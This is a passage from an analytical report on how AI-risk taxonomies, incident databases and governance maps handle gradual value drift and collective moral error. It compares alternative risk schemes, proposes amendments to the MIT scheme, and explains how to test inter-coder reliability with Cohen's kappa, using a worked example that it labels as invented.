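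This doesn't show that people rarely lose agency or values, because a slow change may never count as an incident. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), Sean McGregor, Kevin Paeth and Khoa Lam define an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system is implicated in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. The assistants case has no such event, only 90 retrainings and millions of pieces of advice, each of them sensible enough. If the neglected parents complain, they will complain about their children, not the assistants. The decline is also too slow to make news. If a sociologist published a long-term survey, an editor might create one incident for it, which would count the same as a single fraudulent phone call.

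The charter case would probably enter the record about forty years late. The animals suffer from the first day, but nobody considers this a harm until a later generation tries to change the systems and fails. An extinction in the settled-question case would certainly count as an event, but nobody would be left to report it.

The incident database can record some earlier warnings as "issues", a separate category that McGregor, Paeth and Lam use for alleged harms that have not yet occurred or that nobody has detected. An essay predicting value drift might qualify, but incident counts, which people usually quote, don't include issues.

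The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, for example, reports that the proportion of intentional incidents has risen every year since 2021, as has the proportion caused by humans. One edition attributes 57% of the incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35% across all years. This may well be a real trend in what newspapers report, but the figures would look the same whether or not value drift was getting worse, so they can't support the conclusion that deliberate misuse is the main growing danger. The Initiative itself asks AI assistants that answer questions about its data to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks.

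TIME describes a more promising approach. Simon Mylius, who led the automatic classification, is working on a framework that borrows techniques from disease surveillance, partly because media reports are so noisy. Epidemiologists track the rate of a disease in a population to notice when it rises, rather than waiting for a dramatic case. Researchers could similarly ask a fresh sample of people the same moral questions every year, though they would need to start before the drift begins. TIME also reports a rise in incidents of human-computer interaction, including those that involve "ChatGPT psychosis", so psychological harm can enter the record when an identifiable person suffers it.

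### A documented error in the mapping of AI laws

The clearest documented effect of miscoding comes from a project on AGORA, an archive of laws and other governance documents kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers from MIT and CSET first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify over 950 documents by the risks they cover, among other things. Governance failure (6.5) came out as one of the three most covered subdomains.

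The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* now carries a note that the model does not interpret "governance failure" well enough to support the finding. The Initiative explains that the model tended to exaggerate coverage when a document contained language about governance. Laws are full of such language, but a law that sets up a licensing office isn't necessarily about the danger that regulation will fail to keep up with AI.

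The researchers deserve credit for finding and publishing this error. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses more than 1,000 documents from a snapshot of 23 March 2026. It says that a systematic validation study is still under way and that spot-checks help the team correct misclassifications. But the page that explains the exaggeration still lists governance failure among the most covered subdomains, so a hurried reader could repeat the claim.

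The notice about the 2026 update, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, doesn't list Entity or Intent among the classifications used. Problems with those codes therefore shouldn't affect the map, but a missing subdomain could. Suppose a country tried to protect people's moral judgement by banning companies from training assistants on users' approval. The map would have to show this law under lost agency or overreliance, or leave it out.

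The risks that look neglected also depend on who drew up the categories. In the MIT map, the least covered subdomains include AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post that scores policies against a different list of risks, gives its "Human & Societal" category an average of 0.35 and "Alignment & Control" 1.04. The two exercises aren't comparable, but neither can show that a risk is neglected if the risk isn't on its list.

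A gap in the categories now affects several datasets at once. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026) presents a tool that shows the risks, incidents and governance documents for each subdomain side by side. All three collections use the same list of subdomains, which has no heading for collective philosophical error. A reader might wrongly take its absence from each collection as independent evidence that the problem is unimportant.

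### The test cases under other schemes

Other classifications of AI risks might suit these failures better. This report applies four of them to the test cases below, which the schemes' own authors have not coded.

Two of the schemes deal with harms that nobody is obviously to blame for. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe object to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, because this directs attention to the last step before a harm, when a system misbehaves or a person misuses it. They add a structural perspective, which considers how AI changes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation shapes AI. For example, if AI made it easier to find an enemy's nuclear submarines, governments might become more willing to strike first, even though every system worked and nobody misused one.

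The assistants case fits this perspective well. Each company trains on approval partly because its competitors do, so the useful question is how to change the incentives for all of them. The perspective fits the settled-question case less well, because the experts could have made their mistake even with perfect incentives. It also does little to distinguish risks by what they damage, so it covers both lost moral standards and an unstable nuclear balance.

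Critch and Russell's TASRA separates harms without a single responsible party from five other types: impacts bigger than an AI system's creators expected, impacts worse than they expected, harms they willfully allow as a side effect of pursuing something else, weaponisation by criminals, and weaponisation by states.

This solves two problems with the MIT code for Intent. The charter case counts as worse than expected, so it no longer shares a code with sabotage. If the companies in the assistants case ignore an accurate forecast of the drift, their conduct counts as willful indifference, which is distinct from both fraud and an honest surprise. But TASRA is mainly about the people who create AI systems, whereas in the settled-question case experts and governments make the crucial mistake and the creators of the AI advisers have done little wrong.

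The other two schemes pay more attention to how a harm develops. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

The settled-question case fits this description better than the assistants case does. Governments stop paying for protection against extinction, and years later a pandemic arrives that they could have stopped. The assistants case is gradual but doesn't require a collapse. The society of year 30 might be rich, peaceful and stable while people care much less about each other. The charter case fits neither type, because its most important damage happens quietly on the day of release, when the mistake becomes permanent.

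Chin's paper on catastrophic risks, one of the repository's sources, describes each risk by seven attributes: intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order. Competency separates all three test cases from software failures, because the AI systems in them work well. Polarity, in its usual sense of whether one actor or many are involved, separates the charter's single coalition from the many companies and users in the assistants case. Order can separate the charter's systems, which apply a mistaken value directly, from the assistants, which do harm indirectly by changing people who then neglect each other.

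Linearity is harder to apply. If "linear" means growing at a steady rate, the assistants case is linear, because standards fall by half a point every round. If it means that causes run in one direction, the case is nonlinear, because users and assistants keep influencing each other. A coder would need to know which meaning applies before using the attribute to detect feedback loops.

| Scheme | Assistants case | Settled-question case | Charter case | What it loses |
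|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, misuse and structure | Structure | Structure, loosely | Structure, or an accident of design | What is damaged |
| TASRA | Diffusion of responsibility, or willful indifference after a forecast | Diffusion of responsibility, loosely | Worse than expected | Mistakes by people who don't create AI |
| Decisive and accumulative risks | Accumulative, but without a collapse | Accumulative | Neither | Permanent harms without a catastrophe |
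| Chin's attributes | Many actors, feedback, indirect | Many actors, little feedback, indirect | One coalition, no feedback, direct | Whether people can still correct the mistake |

Chin's attributes separate the three cases best, since seven attributes can carry more information than one label. TASRA best explains what the people responsible had in mind. However, none of the four schemes has a way to record that a society is wrong about a moral or philosophical question. Replacing the MIT scheme with any of them would improve the coding of value drift much more than the coding of collective philosophical error.

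### Small changes to the MIT scheme

The team could amend its scheme rather than replace it, as it did when it added multi-agent risks. It chose three levels for each causal dimension to keep the scheme simple, and this preference has some indirect support. According to a second-hand summary, learnbydoingwithsteven's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers who map AI laws replaced a five-point scale of coverage with a three-point one because it was more reliable. An extra level or field is therefore worth adding only if its benefits outweigh the work and disagreements it would cause.

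Splitting the Entity code Other would take fairly little work. The new levels could be "interaction", for harms that people and AI systems produce together, "neither", for causes such as earthquakes, and "unspecified". About 300 risks have the code Other, and at five minutes each, one person could recode them from the stored quotations in 25 hours. But nearly every AI harm involves both people and machines, so coders would need a strict rule for "interaction", for example that the document must describe influence in both directions. Under that rule, a campaigner who generates fake news would still be coded as Human, a full description of the assistants case would be coded as "interaction", and the charter case would keep its current code.

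The AI Incident Database includes another classification that records how people and systems share a decision. The assistants fit its level for systems that suggest an action to a person, who then actively chooses it. But this level describes a single decision, so it wouldn't show that the advice is slowly changing the person who decides.

Allowing several codes for each risk would mainly help people find entries. The project on AI laws shows that this is feasible, because its program rates every document against all the subdomains. It also shows that codes can be applied too freely, since the program found governance failure far too often. The team could limit coders to two subdomains and use only the main one for totals, so that each risk still counts once. A search for lost agency would then find documents about the assistants case that are coded mainly as overreliance. The settled-question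 case would gain little from a second code, because both codes would fit it poorly.

The team could also record whose expectation an Intent code refers to. The charter case would then be coded "Intentional, expected by the coalition", which is more precise but still sounds like sabotage. To distinguish it from sabotage, coders would also have to note whether those people regarded the outcome as a harm, as a saboteur normally does and the coalition did not. Recording both would also remove most of the ambiguity in the settled-question case, because coders could show that the governments expected a higher risk of extinction and saw nothing wrong with it.

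The main objection is that few documents contain this information. Nearly a third of the coded risks are already marked Other under Intent, often because the source is unclear about intention. Coders would have less work if the new fields were optional and used only for the roughly 500 risks coded Intentional, but they would still have to leave many fields blank.

Onset and duration would be easier to record than severity and probability, which the team postponed, because coders would only need to copy what a document says rather than make difficult estimates. They could code onset as "gradual" or "sudden" and add a rough duration where the source gives one. The assistants case would then be coded as gradual and lasting decades. However, this amendment wouldn't record when a mistake becomes irreversible, so the charter case would still look much like any other long-lasting fault.

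Only a new subdomain would properly fit the settled-question case. It could cover AI systems that change people's values for the worse without good reason, or that help a society adopt or keep a mistaken moral or philosophical view. Under the as-presented rule, coders would only have to decide whether the source document presents the values as worse or the view as mistaken, without judging this themselves. They already do this for AI welfare (7.5), where they can code a warning about suffering AI systems without knowing whether any AI system can suffer.

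AI welfare has its own subdomain even though only two of the 74 documents mention it. This precedent weakens another objection the team might raise, that too few documents discuss value drift and collective philosophical error. The new subdomain would probably also start with at least two documents, since Clarke and Whittlestone's survey has a part on values and Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper includes value lock-in.

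A more serious problem is that the subdomain would include opposite warnings, such as that AI will make people less religious and that it will make them more so. The number of entries would therefore measure how often authors worry about values, not how much damage AI does to them. The subdomain would also need careful wording, because laws often mention "democratic values" or "shared values", and a language model that codes every law about governance as governance failure might code all of these as damage to values.

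If the team made only two of these changes, splitting Other and adding the subdomain would help most. The current scheme handles harms with joint causes and mistakes about values worst, and these two changes address both. Neither change requires information that the documents usually lack.

### How to test the codes

The team has not yet tested whether outsiders would apply the codes consistently. A suitable test would need at least two coders who did not help write the scheme to code the same passages independently, using only the published wording.

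The passages should include all the entries in 5.2 and 3.2, and some about fraud, which ought to be easy to code. They should also include short accounts of the three test cases, told from different starting points. Because the testers would know the full story behind each account, they could tell whether coders disagreed because the text was vague or because the rule was. Some pairs of coders could use the current scheme and others the amended one.

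Simply counting how often two coders agree would be misleading, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of passages on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each coder assigned codes at random but used each code as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

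The following numbers are invented. Two coders, Ana and Ben, choose an Entity code for each of 100 passages about lost agency:

| | Ben: Human | Ben: AI | Ben: Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: Human** | 20 | 5 | 10 | 35 |
| **Ana: AI** | 4 | 18 | 8 | 30 |
| **Ana: Other** | 6 | 7 | 22 | 35 |
| **Total** | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 18 + 22 = 60 passages, so $p_o = 0.60$. To find $p_e$, multiply their shares for each code and add the results:

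$$p_e = 0.35 \times 0.30 + 0.30 \times 0.30 + 0.35 \times 0.40 = 0.335$$

Kappa is then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.60 - 0.335}{1 - 0.335} \approx 0.40.$$

Ana and Ben achieved only about 40% of the possible improvement over chance agreement, which is too little for a user to base an argument on the Entity codes in this subdomain. In the table, 31 of their 40 disagreements involve Other, so a clearer definition of that code might help more than further training.

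The number of passages also affects how precise the estimate is. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for this result at about 0.25 to 0.54. With only the 46 entries now in 5.2, the interval would be about 0.19 to 0.61, which ranges from poor to fairly good agreement. This is another reason to add specially written passages.

Kappa can also be low when coders usually agree, because it depends on how common each code is. Suppose Ana and Ben each code 90 of 100 fraud passages as Human and the other 10 as Other. They agree on 83 Human passages and three Other passages, so $p_o = 0.86$. But two people who choose Human that often would agree 82% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.22. That low kappa would not be enough to show that fraud is harder to code than lost agency. The testers should publish the full table for each subdomain along with kappa.

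Even a kappa of 1 would not show that a code captures what matters about a risk. If every coder gave the charter case the same causal codes as an act of sabotage, they would agree perfectly, but the codes would not distinguish a well-meaning mistake from an attack. The language model's trouble with governance failure raises the same concern, because a program can misapply a category very consistently.

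The testers could check for this by showing a second group only the codes and asking, for each case, whether anybody wanted to cause harm, whether the AI system worked as intended, and whether people could have noticed the mistake in time to correct it. If this group consistently answered that the people who wrote the charter wanted to cause harm, the testers would know that the coders had agreed on a misleading description.
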